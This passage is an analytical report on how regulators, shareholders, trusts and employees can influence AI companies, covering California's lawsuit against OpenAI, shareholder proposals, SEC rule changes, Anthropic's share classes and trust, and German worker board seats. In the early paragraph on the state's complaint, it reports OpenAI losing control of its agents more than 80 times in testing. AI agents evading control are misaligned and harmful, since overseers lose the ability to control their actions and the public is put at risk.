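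The trial still helped OpenAI's other critics by forcing people to testify and companies to hand over documents. On 6 May, during the trial, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the settlement. The coalition cited Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives about possible directors as a reason to doubt the board's independence. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the foundation was protecting them.

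On 16 November, Bonta instead sued both the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

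Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, which a state can also use against companies that have never had a nonprofit parent. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about an "irreversible loss of control". It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. Under the 2025 settlement, Bonta's office was supposed to get quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about OpenAI's operations. If his account is right, the settlement did not get him the information he needed.

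OpenAI was still preparing for its postponed stock market listing in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the terms to get a better price for its shares. OpenAI cannot cancel the California agreement alone, because both sides must consent in writing. But the foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, and the agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The board would have to notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, which would give him time to decide whether to go to court.

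## What can small investors do with their votes?

The attorneys general could hold up OpenAI's restructuring because its nonprofit had legal duties to the public. Ordinary shareholders have much weaker tools. They can ask for information, vote, put proposals to the other shareholders and sometimes sue. Most of these are harder to do before a company lists its shares on a stock exchange.

### Shares in a private company

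Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating a credible suspicion of wrongdoing. In March 2025 the state narrowed this right to mostly formal documents, such as board minutes and annual accounts, so a shareholder would struggle to obtain emails about a skipped safety test. Many start-ups also ask staff to give up this right when they accept shares. An employee whose shares have not vested is not yet a shareholder, so they cannot inspect records or vote.

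Federal rules require a company that issues its staff more than $10 million of stock within twelve months to show them its accounts and describe the main risks. Large investors negotiate for quarterly figures, budgets and sometimes a seat on the board.

Those investors usually hold preferred shares, which often let them veto a sale or a new share issue. Employees and founders usually hold common shares. Many start-ups have a voting agreement that commits shareholders to elect the directors the founders and main investors choose. The agreement often contains a forced-sale clause, known as a drag-along.

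Suppose founders own 45% of a company, investors own 40% and staff own 15%. The clause applies once the board, the holders of most preferred shares and the holders of most common shares approve a sale. The founders hold three-quarters of the common shares, so they and the investors can approve it without any employee's vote. Staff must then sell their shares, even if the buyer plans to close the safety team. They often give up the right to ask a court for a fairer price. Delaware's highest court upheld such a waiver in 2021, though the shareholders in that case were experienced investors with lawyers.

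Delaware law also lets the holders of enough votes approve a decision in writing, without a meeting, and tell the other shareholders afterwards. Those who object may never find out how many others agree with them.

Small investors cannot easily buy more votes either, because private companies restrict who may buy their shares. OpenAI warned in 2025 that it would not recognise stakes sold without its consent. Some instead buy into a fund that holds one start-up's shares, but the fund's manager casts any votes.

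### How a shareholder proposal works

Listed companies hold a meeting every year, and most shareholders vote beforehand on a ballot the company sends out. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company must include a qualifying shareholder's proposal of up to 500 words. A shareholder qualifies by owning $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. The vote is nearly always advisory, so directors can ignore even a majority. A proposal can generally return to the ballot if it wins at least 5% on its first vote, 15% on its second and 25% after that.

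A company may leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot if it concerns "ordinary business", the daily decisions that belong to managers. A request to delay Google's next Gemini model by six months could easily fall under this exception. Investors therefore tend to ask for reports instead. Someone worried about speed might request a report on what evidence the board requires before a new model helps train its successor.

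The ownership rules exclude some of the people who know most about AI. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which have no votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. A DeepMind researcher with $2 million of these shares cannot vote or file a proposal unless she also buys voting stock. At Anthropic, someone who spent $25,000 in the November 2026 share offering cannot qualify to file a proposal until November 2027, and someone who spent $2,000 must wait until 2029.

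### What shareholders have asked for

Two human rights proposals at Microsoft did unusually well in December 2025. One asked for a report on whether the company prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. It won 26.34% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Microsoft reported that the other, on data operations in places with serious human rights problems, won 27.48%, and that a request for a report on the data it uses for AI won 13.36%.

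The table shows other results, along with estimates of how shareholders voted if one leaves out the founders and other insiders.

| Meeting | Request | Sponsor | Support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 60 investors | 26% | 26% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | 12% | 38% |
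| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9% | 29% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Pension plan of the United Church of Canada | 4% | 12% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | Inspire Investing | 2% | 5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on risks from the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10% | 26% |
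| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO, a union federation | 38% | 38% |

At Amazon, a proposal for a report on how data centres and AI would affect the company's climate targets won 18.4% of the vote in 2026, down from 20.1% in 2025. A proposal for an advisory council on AI that would represent workers won only 0.001%. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports these figures in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

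Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. New proposals with little support caused the latest fall, so it does not show that investors changed their minds. Proposals that returned in 2026 did about as well as before. Support for the data proposal went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and hardly moved at Alphabet. Glass Lewis concludes that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

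It is hard to find a change that these votes caused. Alphabet's directors opposed the audit committee proposal partly because they had created a risk committee in October 2025, eight months before the vote. Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud after journalists reported on it. However, a vote can keep attention on an issue after the press stops covering it. The Microsoft human rights proposal returns to the ballot on 8 December 2026, and its 56 sponsors own more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's sponsors.

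*Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the investors' written case from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, argues that employees had been raising the same risks since 2024 and that Microsoft fired four who took part in protests. Employees and investors can help each other because staff often learn of a problem first, while investors can ask about it without risking their jobs. But staff who pass on internal documents may break their contracts, so investors have to rely mostly on public information.

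Microsoft's other three shareholder proposals for 8 December concern climate disclosure, data operations in conflict zones and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive, according to the German stock site aktiencheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). None of the proposals described here asked a company to delay a model or slow its research, and no investor group appears to have publicly asked an AI company to slow down. A large shareholder could have done so in a private meeting.

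### Counting the votes that founders do not control

Insiders' votes can hide how much support a proposal has among outside shareholders. Suppose insiders cast 60% of the votes at a meeting, all against a proposal, and outsiders cast the other 40%. If the proposal loses with 26% of the total vote, then 65% of the outside votes (26 out of 40) were in favour.

Insiders hold almost all of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and make up 6.9% of the company's shares but 58.9% of its votes. Shareholders cast about 12.4 billion votes on each proposal in 2026, and Class B accounts for 8.4 billion of them, so a proposal that all of Class B opposed could win at most about 32%. A request for equal voting rights won 31.1%. If all of Class B opposed it, nearly every outside vote must have supported it. This level of outside support is an estimate because Alphabet does not publish results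 by share class.

Meta's founder controls 60.8% of the company's votes. At Shopify, which makes software for online shops, 86% of the vote went against a proposal on responsible AI in June 2026, but an estimated 26.7% of independent shareholders supported it (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*).

Founder control does not explain every defeat. Microsoft and Apple have no controlling founder, and most of their shareholders still voted no. At Alphabet, the data proposal would have lost even with the Class B votes excluded.

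### When investors count as a group

Under American securities law, investors who agree to act together in buying, holding or voting shares can count as one owner. If they own more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares, they must disclose their holdings and plans within the SEC's deadline of five business days. At Anthropic's offer price, 5% of the whole company was worth about $55 billion, while small investors in the offering could buy only about 1.5%. Small shareholders could therefore act together without having to disclose under this rule, but they would have to if they made an agreement with a large fund manager, whose votes they would need.

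Large fund managers often own more than 5% of a company, but they can file a shorter disclosure as long as they do not try to influence who controls it. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that a manager might lose this option by pressing a company too hard, for instance by threatening to vote against its directors unless they followed a recommendation. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. A manager can still ask about safety tests and explain its views, but it may have to file the longer disclosure if it threatens to vote against directors unless they pause training.

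### The SEC's plan to end the proposal rule

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they would object, and the staff's answer usually settled the dispute. The staff largely stopped giving these answers in November 2025. They made the change permanent on 14 August 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC makes shareholder proposal no-action pause permanent* (2026). A company must still notify the proposal's sponsor at least 80 days before it files its final voting materials, but a sponsor who disagrees now has to sue.

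Investors brought six such lawsuits in the 2026 season. Three settled, two ended largely in the company's favor and one ended in the sponsor's favor, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). New York pension funds sued the telephone company AT&T, which soon agreed to put their proposal on the ballot. A person with $2,000 of shares is unlikely to hire a lawyer to do the same. In 2025 Amazon tried to leave out twelve proposals, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to leave out seven, and none did.

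The number of shareholder proposals at American companies fell by 19% to 627 in the 2026 season, with the largest falls in social and environmental topics. One law firm found no sign that companies in general had become much more aggressive about excluding proposals. Sponsors may have avoided subjects that companies could easily exclude, which probably include AI safety.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The agency argues that Congress never authorised the rule and that the states and each company's own rules should govern shareholder proposals. Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a permissible proposal at the meeting, but in most cases she would have to send her own voting materials to other shareholders, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. The company could also vote on her proposal on behalf of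 everyone who returned its ballot, unless they ticked a box to stop it, and many people would probably leave the box blank.

The SEC (2026) also wants to end the public notices in which investors argue their case to other shareholders. The sponsors of the Microsoft human rights proposal used one of these notices in October. They could still publish their argument on a website, though fewer shareholders might see it.

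The SEC has a point that people with small stakes can use the rule to pursue causes few other shareholders support. Two of Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals in 2026 were about political bias, and each won about 0.2% of the vote. But the 5% threshold already keeps such proposals from returning the following year. Abolishing the rule would also remove proposals that a quarter of shareholders support.

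A&O Shearman expects the present rule to apply in the 2027 season, and shareholder advocates were still lobbying Congress to save the rule at the start of December (McRitchie, 2026, *Lobby Day*). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). While they can still use the rule to bargain, investors could ask other AI companies to make the same promise.

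### What SpaceX took away

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Musk controls about 85% of the votes, according to National Law Review (2026). SpaceX is legally based in Texas, which lets listed companies set much higher barriers to shareholder action than the federal rule does.

SpaceX said in its prospectus that shareholders must own 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price, to make any proposal other than nominating a director. They must hold those shares for six months before the meeting and ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Musk has enough votes that asking him alone would meet this last condition, but he would be unlikely to support the proposal.

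The 3% minimum also applies to derivative lawsuits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. At other companies, these suits give directors a reason to pay attention to safety. In 2019, after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell had killed three people, Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the company's directors for having no system to monitor food safety. Boeing's directors later settled a claim over their oversight of the 737 MAX, which had crashed twice. Their insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

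AI company directors who never asked for safety reports could face a similar suit. The suit would usually come after the harm, but the prospect of one might prompt directors to ask earlier. Anthropic is a listed public benefit corporation, so shareholders who together own $2 million of its stock can also sue its directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. A dozen well-paid engineers could own that much between them, but they would struggle to win because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

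SpaceX also bans class actions, in which many investors sue together, and sends disputes to a Texas business court, with private arbitration as a fallback. Fortune (2026) reports that pension officials from New York and California objected to the company's rules before the listing. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) says the Texas approach favors clear rules and fewer lawsuits over open-ended review by judges, but also says that a threshold only the largest institutions can meet "meaningfully changes" shareholders' ability to enforce their rights.

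Investors bought the shares anyway. The price rose from $135 to a peak of $225.64 within three trading sessions, then fell by more than 20% over the following week. Law professor Ann Lipton had predicted the demand in The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. She said that a fund manager who stays out of such a large company will seem to underperform if its shares soar. This is a collective action problem too, because fund managers might have won better terms only by jointly refusing to buy.

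### Should diversified investors want caution?

Someone who owns a small piece of every company has a financial reason to care about damage that one company does to the others. Legal scholars such as Madison Condon, in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), have made this argument about climate change, and it also applies to AI.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and all other listed companies are worth $60 trillion. Releasing a model six months early would add $20 billion to the AI company's value, but it carries a 1% chance of an accident that destroys a tenth of the other companies' value, an expected loss of $60 billion. A founder whose wealth is all in the AI company wants the early release. A fund that owns 5% of every company gains $1 billion on its AI shares and expects to lose $3 billion on the rest, so its clients should want to wait.

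Diversified investors also have less reason to worry about a company losing customers to a rival. If customers leave Alphabet for Microsoft, a fund that owns both recovers at least some of the loss. The fund has no offsetting gain if they leave for a private or Chinese company whose shares it does not own.

The conclusion depends heavily on how likely an accident is. With these numbers, the early release becomes worthwhile for the fund if the chance is below one in 300, and nobody can measure such a chance precisely. AI could also benefit the whole portfolio. If an early release made other companies more productive and raised their value by 0.1%, that would be worth another $60 billion. The fund would then expect to come out $1 billion ahead by supporting the release, even with a 1% chance of an accident.

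Even a fund manager who is convinced of the danger has little reason to act. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that managers of index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market, receive only a tiny fraction of any value they create by influencing companies. In the first version of the example, persuading the AI company to wait would leave the fund's clients $2 billion better off. A manager who charges 0.05% of clients' assets would earn an extra $1 million a year. Rival managers would benefit without helping, and the campaign might annoy companies whose staff pension plans the manager hopes to run.

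Fund managers' voting suggests they are reluctant to challenge boards. Vanguard's American funds voted on about 400 environmental and social proposals in the 2024 season and supported none of them. Vanguard thought many of these proposals asked for too much or had little to do with returns, so its record does not prove that it votes this way because of fees.

Fund managers also risk being sued if they ask competing companies to slow down together. In November 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in rival coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. The managers denied it, but a federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. A fund manager who urged Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to agree on a slower schedule would risk a similar lawsuit. Asking each company separately to publish its safety tests would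 be legally safer.

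## Can special shares and trusts hold off pressure from investors?

Founder control leaves small investors with little influence, but it can protect a cautious company from investors who want it to hurry. Anthropic's version is more elaborate than Alphabet's or Meta's because it divides power among the co-founders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and employees. Anthropic said in its prospectus that no public company offered a direct precedent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

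### Who holds which shares

Anthropic has five share classes, and three of them carry votes but no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the terms of Classes A, F, T and N. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also covers Class E.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
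| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters | No |

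The general vote covers matters such as mergers and the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders have more than 50.1% of it, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each founder's own shares will carry 1.6% of the voting power after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven founders vote the same way, they control about 61% of the general vote.

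The seven co-founders hold the single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, where each has one vote. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of them can direct the share, so Dario Amodei needs the support of three others. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes are in favour, 70% of the Class F votes go the same way. Outside shareholders can decide the result in that case, but not when all seven founders vote yes or no, because one side then has at least four votes and directs the share.

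The Class F share has no expiry date. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. It begins to lapse if fewer than three qualifying founders remain for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes it back without payment, according to Libnanews. The trust would keep its right to choose most of the directors.

### What employees can vote on

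Class E shares give staff a vote in the company. NDTV Profit reports that Class E holders vote on limited matters, which Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes as "specified protections". A month before the public filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report in The Information that employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues. None of these accounts lists the matters or gives the share of employees who must agree.

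Mowshowitz, who gives the most specific account of what the votes can do, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, employees help decide who controls the company. But nothing in these accounts suggests that employees could call a vote on a training run or a release date.

Even a vote this narrow could matter to people who want the company to go slower. If the founders need employees' agreement to overrule the trust, employees can protect the trust by refusing. The table shows how many would have to refuse if 6,000 employees had one vote each and all voted.

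| Support the founders need | "No" votes that protect the trust |
|---|---|
| More than half | 3,000 |
| Two-thirds | 2,001 |
| 85% | 901 |

The 546 Anthropic employees on the first day's list for *Pacing the Frontier* would fall short in every row, needing another 355 colleagues at the highest threshold and about 2,450 at the lowest. If Anthropic instead gives more Class E shares to senior or long-serving employees, the people with the most stock to lose would also have the most votes.

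Voting would be much less risky for an employee than resigning. She would keep her job and unvested shares whatever the result, and in a secret ballot her manager would not learn how she voted. She also would not need to know how her colleagues were voting, because she would lose nothing by being in the minority.

Money could still sway her. Suppose the trust favours a pause that she expects to lower the value of her $2 million of stock by 10%. If her vote decides the matter, siding with the trust costs her $200,000, so she will do it only if the pause is worth more than that to her. But, as in Hart and Zingales's takeover example, a vote at least makes her weigh the money against the whole benefit of the pause.

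The founders also influence who can vote, because they run the company that hires the voters. Someone who quits Anthropic in protest and joins OpenAI loses her Class E shares and can no longer help protect the trust.

### How investors could once end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum user loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Under the certificate, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to override the trustees must be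 in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026.

Suppose the threshold was 85% of the votes, with one vote for each Class A share. Before the offering, the founders together owned about 25% of those shares. Even if all the other holders had wanted to end the trust, they would have needed at least three founders to join them.

If Mowshowitz is right about the new rule, the founders now need the support of employees, where they once needed that of nearly all the other shareholders, so investors who dislike a cautious trust have less chance of removing it. But everyone with a say now works at Anthropic, and a pause would delay their own projects and lower the value of their shares.

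### Investors want a faster release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model and holds it back for six months, and most outside shareholders object. They can vote against the three directors the trust does not choose, but they will lose 61% to 39% if the founders stay united. They have no vote on the other four directors, whom the trust chooses. Amazon and Google cannot help them, because their Class N shares have no general voting rights.

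A lawsuit would probably fail too, because Anthropic's directors do not have to put profit first. The company also told buyers in its prospectus that its decisions might conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

The special shares let the founders ignore a shareholder vote, but the founders still have reasons to keep investors happy. If investors sell their shares and the price falls, employees will be poorer, and Anthropic will have to issue more shares to raise the same amount for its computing bills. The special shares also don't change the funding that Google and Amazon have tied to growth, or the interest rate that rises if Anthropic misses Broadcom's revenue conditions.

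Cautious shareholders can't outvote the founders either. A proposal to delay a model could win at most 39% of the vote if the founders opposed it, even with every other shareholder's support.

### A bidder offers a premium

Suppose Anthropic's shares trade at $100 and a rival makes a takeover bid at $150. Small holders might gladly sell, but their shares would not give the rival control. Even if it bought every Class A share, including the founders', it would have only 49.9% of the general vote.

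The bidder could propose a merger instead. Under Delaware law the board has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so the trust's directors could block the deal if they voted together. If they approved it, four founders could still defeat it with the Class F share.

Directors of an ordinary company would find an offer of $150 hard to refuse. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis draws a comparison with Twitter's directors when Elon Musk bid for their company. Musk offered so much more than their advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take such doubts into account.

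The founders might want to sell, because the extra $50 a share would be worth about $12 billion to each of them. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would leave each with $2.4 billion of the gain. The pledge weakens the temptation, but $2.4 billion is still a lot of money, and a founder might also want the larger sum for charity. The trust's directors matter most in this case, because the founders cannot sell the company without a majority of the board.

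A buyer could get around some of this with a licence-and-hire deal like Google's with Windsurf, which would usually need no shareholder vote. But the board could refuse to license Claude to the founders' new employer, and under the rules before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. If five founders left, Class F would end about eighteen months later. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then become staggered, with only some seats up for election each year. A new majority owner would have to wait longer to replace the directors shareholders elect, and could not replace the trust's four at all.

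### The trust wants a pause

The hardest case is a dispute between the trust and the founders. Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to stop training new models for six months and all seven founders disagree. The trustees cannot order a pause, set the company's strategy or dismiss Amodei. They can advise the board and replace any of their four directors who ignore the advice. If all four then vote for the pause, they outvote the other three directors. The four could also dismiss Amodei if he refused to carry out the pause, and the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove them.

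This works only if the trust has filled its seats. One of its four seats became empty in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned from the board, and it was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Amodei could have defeated the pause with his casting vote.

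If the trust did have its majority, the founders could ask employees to help overrule it. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might side with founders they know over trustees they have hardly met. Voting would also be easier than threatening to resign, so Class E could make the trust weaker than OpenAI's old board was.

But the founders could also lose the vote. OpenAI's directors gave way because they believed nearly everyone would leave with Altman. If 60% of Anthropic's employees voted to keep the trust's powers and the company announced the result, the founders could not credibly claim the whole staff would follow them out. The announcement would also make the number of cautious employees common knowledge. An employee who wants the trust to be able to stop the company therefore has good reason to find out, before a dispute begins, how her colleagues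 would vote.

### How much does founder control add?

Anthropic added the founders' share (Class F) after its first confidential draft of the prospectus, which left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Without Class F, outside shareholders could have elected three directors and voted down a merger. They still could not have forced the company to release a model, because the trust would have chosen the other four directors.

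Class F therefore adds less protection against impatient investors than you might expect from its 50.1% of the votes. It keeps critics off the board and prevents a future buyer from gradually acquiring a majority of the votes. If the earlier rule had stayed in place after the listing, Class F might also have stopped investors from ending the trust, depending on whose votes counted.

A reasonable argument for having both the trust and the founders' share is that if either group lost its caution, the other could still refuse to sell the company. Trustees choose their own successors, so a few poor choices could give control of the trust to people who want Anthropic to go faster. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have worked on AI safety for years, and Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

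The weakness is that few people can correct the founders if the founders themselves want to hurry. Each founder holds shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, while the trustees have no financial stake. Before the listing, investors in preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Now the trust and the founders can elect the whole board between them, so no director depends on outside shareholders for a seat. Employees have not gained a seat either, since nobody reports that Class E elects directors.

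Investors have accepted terms like these. Of the American companies that went public in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with two or more classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Those returns help explain why investors buy the shares, but they don't show whether founders use their freedom to be careful.

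### What the trust has done so far

The trust took nearly three years to fill a majority of the board. It did so in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Kreps left about five weeks later, and the trust lost its majority. The board is the trust's only formal means of slowing the company, so the trust should not have left that seat empty for months, especially while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

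By late October the trust had four trustees and an empty fifth seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance but not for AI safety, and its membership supports his view. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation in September, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. The trustees can hire experts or listen to worried employees, but they would find it harder than a specialist would to tell the founders that a particular test was inadequate.

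No public account shows the trust delaying a model or removing a director. It may have done more in private. OpenAI's safety committee had asked for delays, and outsiders learned of this only from court testimony.

The best public test of the trust so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion, and wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. The 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause even if other companies didn't. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

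The policy let the board approve changes after consulting the trust, without needing its consent. There is no public sign that the trustees objected. They may have agreed with the argument about rivals, which is a serious one. If so, the trust offers little protection against competition, the pressure that Anthropic itself considers strongest. Special shares stop investors from voting the founders out, but the company still faces pressure when a competitor releases a better model.

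Employees had relied on the old promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that, according to one longtime critic, employees told him more than a dozen times that the safety policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the sirens. But their employer could change the policy without asking them. If employees had held a binding vote on such changes, executives would have had to persuade a majority of them first.

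## How have workers in other firms gained a say over strategy?

Anthropic's employees had no vote when the company rewrote its safety policy. Workers in some other firms do vote on large decisions, because they elect directors, own a block of shares, or work for a company that a trust owns on their behalf. They have mostly used these votes to protect their jobs and pay.

### Staff directors in Germany

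Codetermination is employees' legal right to elect some of a company's directors. Its best-known form is German. Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and approves the biggest decisions. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger ones (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026).

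Staff who hold half the seats on a board still have less power than the shareholders, because the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, has a second vote in a tie. If ten staff directors vote against closing a laboratory and ten shareholder directors vote for it, the chair votes again and the laboratory closes.

German employees can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five staff, and about 40% of German workers have one. The council shares decisions with managers on working hours, leave, staff monitoring and dismissals. A works council at an AI company could not veto a model, but it could refuse to let engineers work weekends to finish one early, because managers need its agreement before they order overtime. If the two sides could not agree, an outside panel would decide.

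### Did staff directors drive investors away?

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with rights like these would start "eating it up", meaning they would turn the company's assets into their own income. Investors would foresee this and stop supplying capital. If Jensen and Meckling were right, an AI company with staff directors could not pay for its computers.

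A change in German law later made the prediction testable. Until 1994, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to let workers elect a third of its supervisory board. Corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 were exempt unless they grew past 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their worker-elected directors. Politicians agreed on this rule in a last-minute compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

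*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. It made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. If older companies of both types paid 3% more than younger ones, the gap would be due to the companies' age rather than to staff directors.

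They found almost no difference in pay after allowing for workers' age and education. The evidence rules out an effect on wages of more than about 4%, whereas American union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than other workers. They also estimated that the corporations with staff directors had at least 50% more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, the reverse of what Jensen and Meckling had predicted. The margin of error was wide, so the true difference could be much smaller.

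Most of these companies were small, and shareholders could outvote the staff directors in all of them. Results from other countries are similar. In 1991, when Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation, wages rose slightly and output per worker rose more. Finnish companies and their workers negotiate the form of representation, and it is often closer to sharing information than to sharing power. Jäger and Schoefer caution against assuming that the United States would see the same effects, because European countries have other institutions that encourage managers and workers to cooperate.

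Staff directors do not seem to scare off investors or make companies more hesitant, so the findings are only partly encouraging for someone who wants AI companies to slow down. Berthold Huber, who represented workers on the board of the engineering company Siemens, said the aim was to protect the company for the long term through investment and innovation. A staff director who shared his view would probably vote to build a new data centre. The German study measured pay and capital, so it cannot show whether companies with staff directors do less harm to the public.

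### Volkswagen's factories

Workers at Volkswagen have more power than the general rules give them. They fill ten of the twenty seats on the supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony, which holds 20% of the shareholder votes, appoints two more directors. The state's politicians want to keep the local factories open. When the two groups vote together, they have a majority of twelve, so the chair's tie-breaking vote can't defeat them. A special law also requires two-thirds of the board, or fourteen directors, to approve opening or moving a plant, so the ten staff directors can block such a decision on their own.

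In September 2024 Volkswagen's managers said they might close factories in Germany for the first time, and cancelled a job guarantee that dated from 1994. Nearly 100,000 workers walked out for several hours on 2 December. Under an agreement reached on 20 December, Volkswagen closed no plant immediately and promised not to dismiss anyone for business reasons before the end of 2030. In exchange, the union gave up pay rises and accepted more than 35,000 job cuts through retirement and voluntary departures. The staff's seats on the board and the strikes both put pressure on the managers, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

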